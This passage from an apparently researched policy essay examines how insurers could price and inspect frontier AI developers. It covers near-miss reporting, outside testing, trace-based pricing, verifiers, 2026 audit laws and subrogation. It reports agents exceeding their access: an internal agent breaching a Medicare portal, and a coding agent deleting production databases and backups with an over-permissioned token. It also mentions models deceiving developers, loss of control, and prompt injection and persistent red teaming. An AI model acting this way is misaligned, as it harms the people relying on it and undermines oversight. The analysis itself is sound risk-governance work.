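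Even a good estimate of the overall risk may not reveal which developer is dangerous, as with the $40 million pooled premium for the three developers in the earlier example. The nuclear insurers' estimate of how often serious incidents would happen was also an average, so it is evidence that insurers can set the right general price for a new risk, but not that they can tell safer buyers from riskier ones.

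Nuclear insurers tried to tell plants apart through inspections, which supports Trout's view that specialised insurers and mutuals inspect more than general ones. The analogy to AI is difficult, however, because the insurers' engineers understood reactors much better than anyone understands frontier models.

### Whether a handful of developers resemble millions of companies

The analogy with cyber insurance is weakest on the cost of inspection. In the earlier example, a $25,000 inspection could save a careful company at most $10,000. The safest of the three AI developers would save $30 million a year if it could prove how safe it was, so it would willingly pay $5 million for an inspection. These figures support Trout's view that a few large policies justify more scrutiny than many small ones, and the people he spoke to in the industry also support it.

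But the argument only works if the policies are large. At Trout's rough figure of 2% for the average price of cover, a $50 million policy would bring in $1 million a year, a fifth of the cost of a $5 million inspection. A $20 billion policy would bring in $400 million, and the same inspection would take just over 1% of it. Insurers now sell frontier developers policies closer to the smaller size. If a mandate required only low limits, insurers would have little more reason to inspect than cyber insurers did.

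| | American cyber insurance | Compulsory cover for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | At least 4 million firms in 2020 | A handful |
| Value of inspecting one customer | Often less than the inspection costs | High, if the limits are in the billions |
| Past claims | Many, though they go out of date | Very few |
| Effect of losing one customer | Very small | Could be a large share of the business |
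| Evidence about which safeguards work | Weak | Probably weaker |

Insurers of frontier AI would have fewer past claims to learn from than cyber insurers do. Cyber insurers missed the rise in ransomware, but they learned of their mistake from claims within a year or two. The three developers in the example would have a claim about once every eight years, and by then all of them would have replaced their models many times.

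Inspections would therefore have to make up for the missing claims, so insurers would need to know what to look for. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits, transparency and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Spending more on inspections wouldn't supply the missing knowledge. This is probably the strongest part of their case, because it doesn't depend on how many customers an insurer has.

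Schwarcz and Wolff cite surveys of companies that use AI as evidence. In a 2025 Accenture survey, only 20% of companies were confident that they could secure their generative AI models against cyber risks. IBM found that 13% of the companies it surveyed had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those had no access controls on their AI systems. The IBM result might encourage insurers, who could start by requiring access controls. But to judge how much the controls help, insurers would also need to know what share of the other companies lacked them. Neither survey offers much evidence about frontier developers, whose hardest problem is how their own models will behave.

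Having so few customers also weakens an insurer's bargaining power. A cyber insurer that loses one customer over an intrusive inspection still has thousands of others, whereas an AI insurer with six customers could lose a sixth of its business. If several insurers offered compulsory cover, a developer could threaten to move to whichever one asked the fewest questions. Trout's single specialised insurer would remove this threat.

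### Whether public rules would do better

Developers can't leave a regulator for a rival that asks fewer questions, unless they move to another country. A regulator can also collect reports from every developer, including those without insurance. But Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators would face many of the same difficulties as insurers, such as deciding which safeguards to require. Weil's objection also applies, because a regulator doesn't lose its own money when it misjudges a developer. Schwarcz and Wolff's history of cyber insurance isn't evidence that regulators would have chosen better safeguards, since it mostly covers what happened when governments left the choice to insurers.

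The case for public rules is stronger for compulsory reporting than for detailed safety rules. A government doesn't need to know which safeguards work before it starts to collect incident reports, and the reports could help it find out. They would also help insurers. In Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), Wolff expects disclosure rules to widen the range of AI risks that insurers can price. She also acknowledges that cyber insurers became better at recommending safeguards as they gathered more data. On this point, she and supporters of insurance disagree partly about whether rules or insurance should come first.

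Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. This forecast is compatible with the doubts Abraham expressed with Schwarcz, because an insurance market can grow and pay victims reliably without making its customers safer. Schwarcz and Wolff think cyber insurance did roughly that.

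Schwarcz and Wolff mainly fear that governments will again wait for insurers to solve a problem that needs public rules. They argue that federal cyber reporting could have begun twenty years earlier if regulators had not expected the private sector to collect the data. This is plausible, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Companies had their own reasons to resist reporting failures, and Congress might have been just as slow if it had expected no help from insurers. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by requiring incident reports before or alongside insurance, so that insurers and regulators would not have to start with only what developers chose to tell them.

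## How insurers could learn what developers know

An insurer first learns about a developer from the application form. Trout and colleagues list what underwriters should ask a company that uses AI agents: whether an agent acts or only recommends, how often people override it, who is in charge of AI risk, and whether staff have a procedure for reporting near misses. An insurer can easily check some answers against a system's settings, such as whether an agent follows the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three permissions: handling untrusted input such as web pages, reading private data, and communicating externally or changing internal systems. An attacker who hides an instruction on a web page then can't use the same agent to find a secret and send it out.

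Applicants fill in the form themselves, so they can falsify it. Trout and colleagues say policyholders often answer such questionnaires wrongly, sometimes by mistake. The insurer's usual protection is a right to cancel the policy or refuse a claim if the applicant misstated something important.

That threat only works if the insurer is likely to find out. In the earlier example, the riskiest of the three developers has an 8% yearly chance of a $1 billion accident. Full cover is worth $100 million to it and costs $80 million, so an honest application leaves it $20 million better off. If it claimed to be the safest developer, it would pay only $10 million. Suppose the insurer investigates only after an accident and can prove the lie 70% of the time. The cover is then worth $30 million to the developer, so lying also leaves it $20 million better off. If the insurer were any less likely to prove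 the lie, the developer would do better by lying. Since lawyers already keep many findings about cyberattacks off paper, 70% looks optimistic. A developer that couldn't pay the $1 billion has even less to fear from losing its cover.

Cancellation also hurts victims, who had no part in the application. In many countries, car insurers must by law pay the injured person anyway and can then seek repayment from the driver. The same rule for AI would give insurers more reason to check a developer's answers before selling it a policy, because they might recover little if the developer has few assets.

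A duty to disclose covers only what the applicant knows, so it probably wouldn't have revealed the Medicare breach in early July, before OpenAI had found it.

### Inspections and the nuclear precedent

An inspector can find problems that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. Insurers built the inspection systems for steam boilers, and aviation insurers have long made cover depend on a plane's airworthiness and its pilots' qualifications, as Weil points out. The closest precedent for frontier AI is American Nuclear Insurers, which adjusts its premiums after inspecting plants.

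An insurer can make a premium depend on inspections by multiplying a standard price by a rating factor. Suppose an AI insurer's standard annual premium is $30 million. Its inspectors find that a developer's staff can run internal agents with open internet access and no monitoring, and judge that this makes an accident 30% more likely. The factor is 1.3, so the premium is $39 million. If monitoring would cost $4 million a year and bring the factor back to 1, the developer would save a net $5 million a year by installing it. The insurer can change the price before an accident happens, which is a great advantage when accidents are rare.

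The 30% is a judgment, and the nuclear pool's engineers had a much better basis for theirs. They also inspect a machine that changes slowly, whereas an inspector at a frontier developer would face a huge number of records about systems that the developer might replace within months. OpenAI's own search for incidents covered billions of runs. If one run in a million contained a serious incident, an inspector who read 10,000 random runs would have only about a 1% chance of seeing one. The inspector would need software to search the records, and probably help from the developer's staff, who could then influence what the search found.

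Inspectors could learn more from interviews and from records that staff can't easily rewrite, such as pre-release test results and the history of changes to access permissions. But developers would worry about security, since an inspector's laptop could hold details of unfixed weaknesses in their models.

### New models in the middle of a policy

The length of task that an agent can complete without help doubles roughly every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. If that continues, a policy sold at the start of January will, by the end of December, cover agents that can complete tasks about eight times as long.

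Weil answers that insurers already adjust policies to changing businesses. An employer's premium for workers' compensation insurance is based on its estimated payroll, and the insurer corrects the bill at the end of the year. An AI insurer could do the same with computing power or usage. It would not reassess the policy after an ordinary update, but it would after changes such as a new training run, the release of a model's weights, or the emergence of abilities beyond those it had evaluated.

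Training runs are hard to hide because the developer has to get vast numbers of chips and a lot of electricity from other companies, but new abilities are easier to hide because the developer is usually the first to test for them. Insurers also need to choose which changes trigger a reassessment, and their contracts could copy the definition of a "substantial modification" in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers any significant change in how a model is deployed, such as the release of its weights or a new feature, that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. But the bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. An insurer that used these definitions would not reassess a developer that gave its own staff a more dangerous agent, even though an internal agent has broken into the Medicare portal.

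Repricing also takes away some of the protection that the developer bought. If tests in June show that a new model doubles the developer's risk, its premium doubles in June. The policy still covers accidents, but it doesn't protect the developer from paying more after bad test results. The developer would therefore prefer to agree on a price for the new model before running the most worrying tests. An insurer could prevent this by specifying which test results it must see before it agrees to new terms.

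### Incidents and near misses

Claims against the three developers would be too rare for an insurer to learn much from them, but it could learn faster from near misses. If there were 50 near misses for every accident, a year of honest reports would be better evidence than a decade of claims. The safest developer would average 0.5 near misses a year, the middle one 1.5 and the riskiest 4. If near misses happen independently, the riskiest developer would have only about a 2% chance of getting through a year without one, compared with 61% for the safest.

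The reports are comparable only if all three developers look equally hard for near misses. If the riskiest developer noticed one in eight of its near misses, it would report 0.5 a year, the same as the safest. To avoid rewarding developers for not looking, an insurer could charge more for poor detection. It could measure detection by having testers stage an incident and timing how long the developer takes to notice.

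Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their incident data. Their best precedent is the Closed Claims Project, in which researchers used insurers' records of malpractice claims to develop new safety measures for anaesthetists. Premiums fell and the insurance market grew. Trout and colleagues also propose that governments require companies to disclose severe AI incidents, and that the US standards agency NIST run a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on NASA's system for reporting aviation problems.

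Anonymity should make people more willing to report, but it limits what an insurer can do with the reports. An insurer could learn that agents often break into outside systems during research tasks, and require every developer to guard against that. But it would not know which developer's agents do it most, so the reports would make the average premium more accurate but would not help the insurer match each developer's premium to its risk.

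Mandatory reports with names attached would help more, depending on what developers have to report. The FRONTIER Act defines a "critical safety incident" to include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The Medicare breach caused no harm on that scale and involved no theft of weights. It would count only if it was a loss of control, a term missing from the bill's list of definitions. Many of the most useful near misses could also fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident and stay private.

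### Tests by outsiders

An insurer can also have someone test the AI system itself. Trout and colleagues describe several methods:

- Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks. They make systems easy to compare but are a poor guide to the risk of one particular use.
- Performance evaluations measure how a system does the work it will actually be given, such as how often it invents facts.
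- Red teaming needs to be persistent, since a model that refuses a harmful request at first may agree by the tenth message.
- Chaos testing introduces faults on purpose, for example by corrupting one agent's output to see whether the agents around it contain the damage.

Trout and colleagues would use the scores as a partial substitute for claims data. Suppose testers find that an agent obeys a hidden malicious instruction 3% of the time. If it meets 1,000 such instructions a year and each successful attack costs $20,000, the expected annual loss is $600,000. The test measures only the 3% rate. If the agent actually meets 10,000 malicious instructions a year, the expected loss is $6 million, even if the testers measured that rate correctly.

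A developer can distort test results without lying about them. It might train a model on questions like those in the test, or give the testers a version with stronger safeguards than the one its staff use. The testers might also be incompetent. By one estimate that Trout and colleagues cite, more than 500 firms in Britain sell some kind of assurance about AI, but the national accreditation body has certified few if any of them. An insurer could eventually learn which testers' scores predict claims, though this would take a very long time for the rarest accidents.

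### Pricing from records of what agents did

An AI agent's software can keep a trace, which is a record of every message the agent sends and every tool it uses. Xu and colleagues propose that insurers set prices from these traces combined with what each customer has at stake, because the same agent might do no harm in a test environment but a great deal in a bank.

Their method first sorts each action into a type, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. It then scores the action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain its result is, how late it comes in the task, and how clearly any harm would trace back to the agent. The first score multiplies a weighted sum of the others, so an action that is easy to undo adds little to the risk. The method combines the average score with the scores of the worst actions, and converts the result into a chance of a claim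 and a likely size of loss. The expected claim is

*L* = *pv*(1 − *ρ*) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)]

where *p* is the chance of a claim, *v* is how far the agent's actions explain the loss, *ρ* is the share the customer keeps, *S* is the size of the loss, *D* is the deductible, *C* is the limit, and E means the average over possible losses. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of destroying a database worth $500,000, *v* is 0.8, the customer keeps 10%, the deductible is $50,000 and the limit is $1 million. The expected claim is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $450,000, or $6,480.

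Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks. The insurer's average error was $17,700 a task when it charged one price per product and $569 when it used traces. The test favored traces, because the researchers used their own rules to calculate losses from the traces, and trace-based prices could use the same information. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 of the resulting labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible but doesn't show that the dollar amounts are right. The researchers had no claims data from insurers and took the scale of losses from 31 public cases.

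They also used real traces from an AI coding agent, though the losses still came from their rules. On 5,000 of these traces, the risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is weak evidence for setting an individual premium. The traces were more useful for deciding when a person should step in. On another set of 1,000 traces, intervening whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers gave the same protection but had to review 51.3% of the tasks instead of 18.8%.

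More accurate prices alone didn't keep the simulated insurer solvent. It also had to charge extra to cover the worst losses, and some customers then stopped buying coverage.

Xu and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a fixed job and fixed permissions. They prove that an insurer needs more past traces when more features could matter, and when the traces are less informative. If the traces remove half as much of the squared pricing error, the insurer needs about four times as many. An agent that can do anything has no natural limit on the features that could matter, so they exclude open-ended exploration and agents that set themselves new goals. Much of what a frontier developer does internally falls into these excluded categories.

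The method would work well for the hospital scheduling agent from the first example, but not for the agent in the Medicare portal, where the rule about undoing actions would have misled an insurer. Xu and colleagues treat reading as harmless because it changes nothing, but an agent that reads patients' records has still caused a serious privacy breach.

Traces are cheap to collect, and an insurer can check them far more often than it can send an inspector. But whoever stores a trace can delete or edit it. Trout and colleagues expect insurers eventually to get usage data from the companies that supply the models, which would make it harder for a hospital to hide its mistakes. In a claim against the developer, though, the insurer would be relying on the developer's own records.

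### Licensed private verifiers

Weil wants insurers to do the work that other proposals give to licensed private verifiers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls the licensing approach "regulatory markets". Dean Ball compares it to bank supervision and has argued for a version he calls "private governance", which Fathom, a nonprofit, turned into model legislation. The government would decide what safety outcomes it wants, and the verifiers would check for them. Supporters think private verifiers would understand the technology better than a government agency and could update their standards faster.

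Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own examiners. Manufacturers now pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products too, but he thinks that arrangement works because the people who buy a lamp are the ones it might burn, so they insist on a serious test. A frontier model can hurt people who never bought it. He is more worried when a certificate protects a developer in court, because the developer then has a reason to do what earns the certificate and less reason to reduce other risks.

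The new laws try to keep verifiers independent. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official in the Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. California's SB 813 forbids payments that depend on the result of an assessment. Neither rule fully removes a verifier's incentive to please developers in order to win repeat business.

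Suppose a verifier earns a profit of $3 million a year from the riskiest developer and holds a licence worth $30 million. If it approves the developer, it has an 8% chance each year of losing the licence after an accident. That is an expected loss of $2.4 million a year, so the verifier still gains $0.6 million by keeping the client. An insurer that charged this developer the same premium as the safest one would expect to lose $70 million a year. A more valuable licence would make the verifier stricter, but it would need to be worth about $875 million for the verifier's expected loss to match the insurer's.

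Trout thinks that proposals for new kinds of private regulator needlessly duplicate insurance, a mature industry that governments already know how to regulate. But insurers could also hire verifiers directly, as Weil suggests. Trout and colleagues would let insurers use the audit reports that developers already have, which is cheaper but leaves the choice of auditor with the developer. Their blueprint lists Weil and Bri Treece of Fathom as contributors, although contributors didn't have to endorse all of it.

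To lower a premium because a model had passed a verifier's review, an insurer would need to see the evidence behind the pass. The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $10 billion of expected benefits and $1 billion of expected harm could pass, but an insurer pays for the harm and gets no share of the benefits. The verifier would also concentrate on accidents that cost over $1 billion, but the largest AI policy Munich Re sells covers at most $50 million.

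### Whether an insurer would share what it learns

An insurer that discovers a developer is unusually safe has good reason to keep that secret. Suppose it spends $5 million on an inspection and finds that the safest developer's expected loss is $10 million. It needs to charge $15 million to recover its costs. If it published the finding, a rival could offer the same cover for $11 million without inspecting anything. Secrecy lets the first insurer keep the customer, at least until the developer shows the report to others. If the insurer finds that a developer is unusually dangerous, it can raise the price or refuse cover. But announcing the reason could drive away other customers who value their privacy, and might give victims' lawyers evidence for claims that the insurer would have to pay.

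Weil says his proposed duty to publish risk assessments would extend normal practice, since American insurers already file their rates and policy forms with state regulators. However, an assessment of one developer's unreleased models is much more sensitive than a rate schedule, which describes how an insurer treats a class of customers.

Publishing inspection findings would help explain premiums to outsiders and help them judge risks that the premium doesn't cover, such as a catastrophe far above the policy's limit. But rivals could then use the $5 million inspection for free, so each insurer would prefer to wait for another to inspect first. Developers could solve this by paying for inspections themselves, though that would bring back the conflict of interest that Weil objects to in audits. Insurers could also share the cost or leave inspections to a single mutual.

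Developers would probably show an insurer less if they expected it to publish what it learned, for the same reasons that liability already discourages disclosure. A compromise would be to give regulators the full assessment and the public a shorter one. SB 813 has a similar rule for verifiers' annual reports. Verifiers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the complete text for five years. Weil's proposed liability for false assessments could also lead insurers to write vaguely.

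### American audit laws in December 2026

Several American laws and bills would produce evidence that insurers could use.

| Measure | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Federal FRONTIER Act | In a House committee in September 2026 | Yearly audits for large developers, and licensed verifiers for the very largest |
| Connecticut's pilot | Law | Lets a state department approve up to five verifiers |
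| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by the legislature | Independent outside audits |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | A state process for recognising verifiers by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Only registered auditors may sell certain AI audits from 2029 |

None of these measures appears to require insurance. SB 813's final text includes no such requirement, and neither does the official summary of AB 1405. Weil wrote that linking the FRONTIER Act's audits to insurance would take an amendment, and he describes Connecticut's law only as a pilot for verifiers. *A view from DC*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, identifies outside audits as the main difference between the Illinois bill and earlier transparency laws in California and New York, and doesn't mention insurance.

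Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the official final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). CIO Dive, a trade news site, also reported the signing. Weil had written in July that the bill had failed, but that mistake may have come from changes to the bill. An early version told courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified, unless the victim proved otherwise, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final law dropped that protection and says only that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

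SB 813 will reveal little about any particular developer. It doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier, and the verifiers' annual reports must describe their methods and funding but not their findings. AB 1405 requires auditors to be independent and protects their employees who report wrongdoing, but the auditor gives its report to the company it examined, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An insurer would have to get the report from the developer, and could refuse to sell cover without it. Under a mandate, few developers could refuse every insurer that asked for the report.

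The FRONTIER Act would go furthest. A developer would count as large if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they followed them. Licensed verifiers would also judge whether the framework was good enough, but only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. A small developer with a dangerous model could fall below both thresholds.

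The bill would also set national rules for incident reporting, according to the sponsors' summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

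## Insurers' claims on recoveries from those who caused the harm

After paying for a loss, an insurer can try to recover the money from whoever caused it, a right called subrogation. The dispute may reveal facts about the developer that the insurer did not learn from application forms or audits before the accident.

### From the loss to the recovery

Suppose a parcel company uses an AI agent to manage its orders, and the agent erases the order records. The damage comes to $1 million, and the company has first-party insurance with a limit of $800,000. The insurer pays before it pursues anyone else, which is the usual order according to Lunt (2018), in *What Is Subrogation?*. The whole process could go like this:

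1. The company reports the loss, and the insurer pays it $800,000.
2. The payment gives the insurer the company's right to claim that $800,000 from whoever was at fault. The company keeps its claim to the other $200,000.
3. The insurer's investigators trace the deletion to a fault in the developer's model, and the insurer threatens to sue.
4. The developer settles both claims for $500,000.
5. The insurer and the company divide the $500,000.

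Under the "made whole" rule, the default in American law, the insured company recovers its unpaid loss before the insurer takes a share. If $500,000 is recovered and $200,000 of the company's loss is still unpaid, the company takes the first $200,000 and the insurer gets $300,000. If the policy lets the insurer take its money first, the insurer may keep the full $500,000.

These recoveries can be large. *Subrogation and the Theory of Insurance When Suits Can Be Brought* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2017) cites a study in which car insurers recovered 27% of what they paid for collisions. But a car insurer usually knows who the other driver was, while the cause of an AI accident can be hard to identify.

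In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS Software in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). It also deleted the backups, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. The agent had broken safety rules and used an access token, a digital key, that carried too many permissions. An insurer that paid for such a loss could argue that the model was faulty. The model's developer would probably reply that nobody should have left the token where the agent could use it.

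### Who can claim from whom

Insurers could bring three main kinds of claim after an accident involving a frontier model. An accident involving the hospital scheduling agent from the first example could lead to all three.

| Insurer that has paid | Whom it pursues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A victim's insurer | The developer | A health insurer pays for a patient's extra treatment and claims the cost from the developer |
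| The deployer's insurer | The developer | The hospital's liability insurer compensates the patient and then uses the hospital's own claim against the developer |
| The developer's insurer | A deployer or supplier | The developer's insurer compensates the patient and then claims from a hospital that had switched off the safeguards |

Recoveries by the patients' or the hospital's insurers shift the loss towards the developer, while recoveries by the developer's insurer from the hospital shift it away, as they should if the hospital caused the accident. But a rich developer's insurer might also push losses onto deployers that can't afford a long lawsuit, and the developer's claims record would then make its models look safer than they are.

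### Rules that limit the insurer

An insurer that takes over a claim gets no better claim than its policyholder had. PropertyCasualty360's *Subrogation* (2014) quotes a legal dictionary's definition that the new claimant "succeeds to the rights of the other". So the developer can use any defence against the insurer that it could have used against the parcel company, such as that the company missed a deadline for suing or gave the agent permissions it didn't need.

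The insurer must also have owed the money it paid. *The Societal Benefits Of Subrogation*, by the law firm MWL, lists as one condition that the insurer did not "volunteer" to pay. This could matter for AI because insurers often disagree about which policy applies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can describe the same AI loss as a cyber incident, a technology error or a professional failure. Cyber policies tend to assume that an intruder got in, as Infosecurity Magazine points out, but there is none when a company's own AI agent deletes its files. If an insurer paid such a claim anyway to keep a good customer, the developer could argue that the insurer had volunteered.

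An insurer that refuses a claim has no payment to recover. The spread of AI exclusions would therefore reduce suits against developers as well as payments to victims.

Insurers generally can't sue their own policyholders over a loss they agreed to cover, since the policyholder bought the insurance to avoid bearing that loss. An insurer that covered both the parcel company and the developer would have little reason to sue anyway, because it might be paying itself. If a single mutual insured every frontier developer, as Trout would like, it would also have little to gain from one developer's claim against another.

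An insurer can't collect for a loss that someone else has already compensated. Law Journal Newsletters' *No Double Recovery in Subrogation* (2004) reports that an insurer could not sue one manufacturer after another manufacturer had compensated the policyholder for the same claim. Several companies may supply parts of one AI agent, so the insurer would have to track what its policyholder had collected from each.

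Under other rules, insurers can claim little when people are hurt or killed. According to Polinsky and Shavell, American courts generally let an insurer recover only the kinds of loss it insured, so a health insurer can claim medical bills but not damages for pain. The law also bars life insurers from sharing in damages for wrongful death. If a frontier model caused an accident that killed a hundred people, their families could sue the developer, but the life insurers that had paid the families couldn't. Insurers' recoveries would therefore add the least pressure on developers in accidents that kill many people, which are the ones people fear most.

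### Ten thousand small losses

Recoveries are most useful when many people have each lost too little to sue. Suppose a faulty agent costs 10,000 firms $40,000 each, or $400 million in total. If a suit costs $100,000, no firm will sue on its own, even if it is certain to win.

Now suppose that five insurers each cover 2,000 of the firms. Each insurer pays out $80 million and takes over claims for that amount. A suit over 2,000 claims would cost more than a suit over one, say $4 million, and might have a 50% chance of success. An insurer that sued would expect to recover $40 million, leaving $36 million after the cost of the suit, or $18,000 for each firm it covers.

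Competition should pass this gain on to the firms. In the simplest version of Polinsky and Shavell's model, where the insurer has no other expenses and makes no profit, the premium is

*ph* − *p*(*qh* − *k*)

where *p* is the chance of the loss, *h* is its size, *q* is the chance of winning the suit and *k* is the cost of suing. With a 1% yearly chance of the loss and a share of the legal costs of $2,000 per firm, the premium falls from $400 to $220. Polinsky and Shavell show that the insurer should bring every suit it expects to profit from. Policyholders on their own would pass up some of these suits because they dislike the risk of losing. The model treats one loss at a time, but Polinsky and Shavell also expect insurers to litigate more cheaply than policyholders because of their scale and because they have already gathered facts about the loss.

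The recoveries also give the developer a reason to be careful. Suppose it could halve the chance of the fault by spending $800,000 a year on testing. If nobody sues, the testing doesn't reduce the damages it pays. If all five insurers sue, the testing cuts its expected damages from $2 million a year to $1 million, which saves $200,000 more than the testing costs.

The firms might get a similar result without insurers by combining their claims in a class action or another kind of aggregate litigation. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that lawmakers dealing with the use of AI should also attend to such procedures. If aggregate suits were easy to bring, insurers' recoveries would add less. But the firms' contracts might require each of them to arbitrate separately, or a court might decide that their losses differed too much for one case. An insurer would face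 some of these obstacles too, though it would have records of all 2,000 losses and the money to pursue the claims.

### Contracts that cap or waive the claim

A developer can remove most of the value of these claims by capping its liability in its contracts with customers. *AI Insurance Problem*, a post on an investors' forum, says that every major AI vendor limits its liability to 12 months of fees. A forum post is weak evidence about any particular contract, and large customers can often negotiate their own terms, but 12 months of fees is a plausible cap to try in the example.

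If each firm pays $1,200 a year for the agent, an insurer with 2,000 claims can recover at most $2.4 million instead of $80 million. With a 50% chance of winning, it expects $1.2 million from a suit that costs $4 million, so it doesn't sue. The firms' premiums go back to $400, and the developer no longer has a reason to pay for the testing. With the other numbers unchanged, suing would be worthwhile if each firm paid more than $4,000 a year for the agent.

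In a waiver of subrogation, the customer goes further and agrees that its insurer won't pursue the developer at all. An insurer that cares about recoveries should want to see both kinds of clause before setting a price, because in the example they raise its expected cost by $180 a firm.

Banning such clauses would help customers only if it led to enough extra safety, because a developer without a cap would charge its customers for the risk. If the developer didn't do the extra testing, each firm would pay $200 more for the agent and $180 less for insurance. Each firm would be $20 worse off because of the insurers' legal fees, and the developer's own legal fees would add to that loss. If losing the cap persuaded the developer to test, each firm's total cost, counting insurance and what the developer charged for testing and damages, would fall from $400 to $290.

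Cooter (1997), in *Commodifying Liability*, imagines an ideal market to argue that competition can solve many of the problems courts see in contracts that shift liability. Customers in such a market would notice that the testing costs $80 a firm and saves $200 in expected losses, and they would choose a developer that did it, with or without a cap. Frontier AI customers usually can't see whether a developer has tested properly, so a careless developer can keep both its cap and its customers. This is the main reason to worry about caps between businesses.

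A contractual cap on liability doesn't bind people who have no contract with the developer. If the agent had damaged their property, their insurers could claim the full amount from the developer, provided they could prove that it was liable.

### What recoveries reveal about a developer

No published model appears to combine subrogation with a developer that knows more about its own risk than insurers do. Polinsky and Shavell knew of only three earlier formal treatments of subrogation. In their basic model, everyone knows the chances of an accident and of winning a suit. In another version, policyholders can hide how careful they are, but that version doesn't include private information held by the company that caused the harm. The effect on AI premiums therefore has to be inferred from general theory, and nobody has tested it.

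Recoveries put the loss on the record of the company that caused it. Without them, the $400 million would appear only in the claims of 10,000 ordinary businesses, and the developer's own liability insurer might never hear of it. After five successful suits, that insurer would have a large bill and good reason to raise the developer's premium. The businesses' premiums could also be lower. According to MWL's *The Importance of Subrogation*, an employer's premium for American workers' compensation insurance reflects subrogation recoveries, so the employer needn't bear the full cost of an accident that someone else caused.

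A lawsuit can also give the plaintiff access to the developer's files, because American courts let each side demand relevant documents from the other. These might include test results, internal warnings and records of earlier incidents. A firm with a $40,000 loss couldn't pay experts to read them, but an insurer with $80 million at stake could.

A suit produces evidence only after the harm has happened, and by then the evidence may be years old. If a suit ended three years after the accident and the developer had released a new model every six months, the documents would describe a model about six generations back. Evidence about the company's habits would stay useful longer. If an insurer found that managers had repeatedly ignored their own testers, it would still want to consider that when pricing the next model.

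The developer can also pay to keep the documents private. Suppose its premiums would rise by $10 million a year if other insurers saw them. It could offer one of the five insurers $50 million to settle a claim worth $40 million on average, on condition that the insurer keep the documents secret. The insurer would probably accept, and the more damaging the documents were, the more the developer would pay. A court order might also forbid the insurer from using the documents outside the lawsuit.

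More suits could make developers more reluctant to investigate their own systems, a worry Ramakrishnan raises about liability in general. If small losses never reach court, an embarrassing test report does the developer little harm. Once insurers bundle those losses, the same report could help the insurers win hundreds of millions of dollars. Recoveries therefore give developers more reason to prevent accidents, but also more reason to avoid creating evidence about them.

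Recoveries may also give the customers' insurers less reason to investigate. Suppose a firm can use one of two models, which have a 1% and a 3% yearly chance of causing the $40,000 loss. The expected yearly claims are $400 and $1,200, so it is worth spending $300 to check which model the firm uses. If the insurer could recover 90% of each loss after legal costs, the difference in its expected net cost would shrink from $800 to $80, and the check would no longer be worthwhile. At the 45% recovery in the earlier example, the difference would be $440 and the insurer would still check.

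This loss matters less if the developer does pay the other 90%, because the developer or its insurer then has the stronger reason to measure the risk. Insurers also have little knowledge to lose if CSIS is right that they can't see which models their customers run. The worst case would be an insurer that expected large recoveries, didn't check, and later found that a cap had made its claims nearly worthless.

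An insurer that hopes to recover needs good evidence after an accident. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. The report could help an insurer sue the developer and advise its other customers. But a firm that has already received its payout may not want to spend weeks helping with a lawsuit against a company whose model it still uses. Policies usually require this help, and Polinsky and Shavell suggest that a share of the recovery would encourage the firm to cooperate.

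Their model offers another reason for sharing. Suppose a policy pays only $32,000 of the $40,000 loss, so that the firm has a reason to restrict its agent's permissions. If a court finds that the developer caused the loss, the insurer can give the firm some of the missing $8,000. The promise of this money doesn't make the firm careless, because it gets nothing extra when the accident was its own fault. This works only if courts can tell whether the developer or the firm was at fault, which might be difficult in a case like PocketOS.

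### Insuring the same injury twice

Many legal scholars think victims will rarely be able to prove that a developer was careless or that its model was defective, because nobody can see how the model reached its decision. They therefore favour strict enterprise liability, under which companies that sell AI would pay for the injuries it causes without victims having to prove carelessness or a defect. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that this rule could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, is in charge of drafting the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

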